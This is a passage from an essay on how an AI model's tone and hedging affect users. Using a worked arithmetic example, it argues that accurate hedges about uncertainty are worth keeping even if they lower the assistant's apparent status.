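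They would rather train models to write for the person who will read the document. Someone who asks for a cover letter in a friendly, hesitant way would then get a friendly answer and a confident letter. Models already seem to do this for politeness, so it should be possible for formality too. More generally, an assistant can match the user's tone in conversation, as long as this doesn't change the quality of its advice or the style of anything meant for someone else.

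### Honest hedges and apparent status

Avoiding an unwanted impression can conflict with telling the truth. Listeners tend to think less of speakers who hedge, and some associate hedging with women. But if an assistant dropped accurate hedges to protect its status, it would overstate its certainty.

There is a reasonable case for dropping hedges. Users sometimes reject correct advice when it is hedged. If hedges also lower the assistant's overall standing, users may start to ignore its confident answers too. A developer who worries about stereotypes may also not want to create another apologetic assistant that sounds like a woman.

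An invented example helps to weigh this up. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions. On 80 of them it is right 95% of the time, and on the other 20 it is right half the time. If it never hedges and users accept everything, they end up with 86 correct answers:

80 × 0.95 + 20 × 0.5 = 86

Now suppose that it hedges on the 20 doubtful questions, and that users look those up and get 80% of them right:

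80 × 0.95 + 20 × 0.8 = 92

With the hedges, users get six more answers right. But suppose the hedges also make the assistant sound so unsure that users ignore a share s of its plain answers and guess instead, with a 50% chance of being right. Users then lose 80 × (0.95 − 0.5) × s = 36s correct answers. The hedges are worth keeping if 36s is less than 6, that is, if users ignore fewer than one in six plain answers.

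In Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, hedging some answers didn't make people noticeably less willing to accept the plain ones, which suggests that the real share is much lower, at least in the short run. But the break-even point depends on the invented figures, and it would be lower if the assistant had fewer doubtful answers or if users had no good way to check them.

An assistant should keep the hedges that reflect its chance of being wrong. Dropping them would make it seem higher in status by hiding something users need to know, and would most mislead the users who are most impressed by confidence. It can safely drop hedges on answers it is sure of and apologies for mistakes it hasn't made, since these may lower its perceived status without giving users any useful information.

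The assistant can also explain why it is unsure. It could tell the owner of the cactus with the brown base, "A brown base can mean rot or just age. If it feels soft, it's probably rot." This is as honest as "I'm not sure, but it might be rot", but it sounds more knowledgeable and tells the owner how to check.
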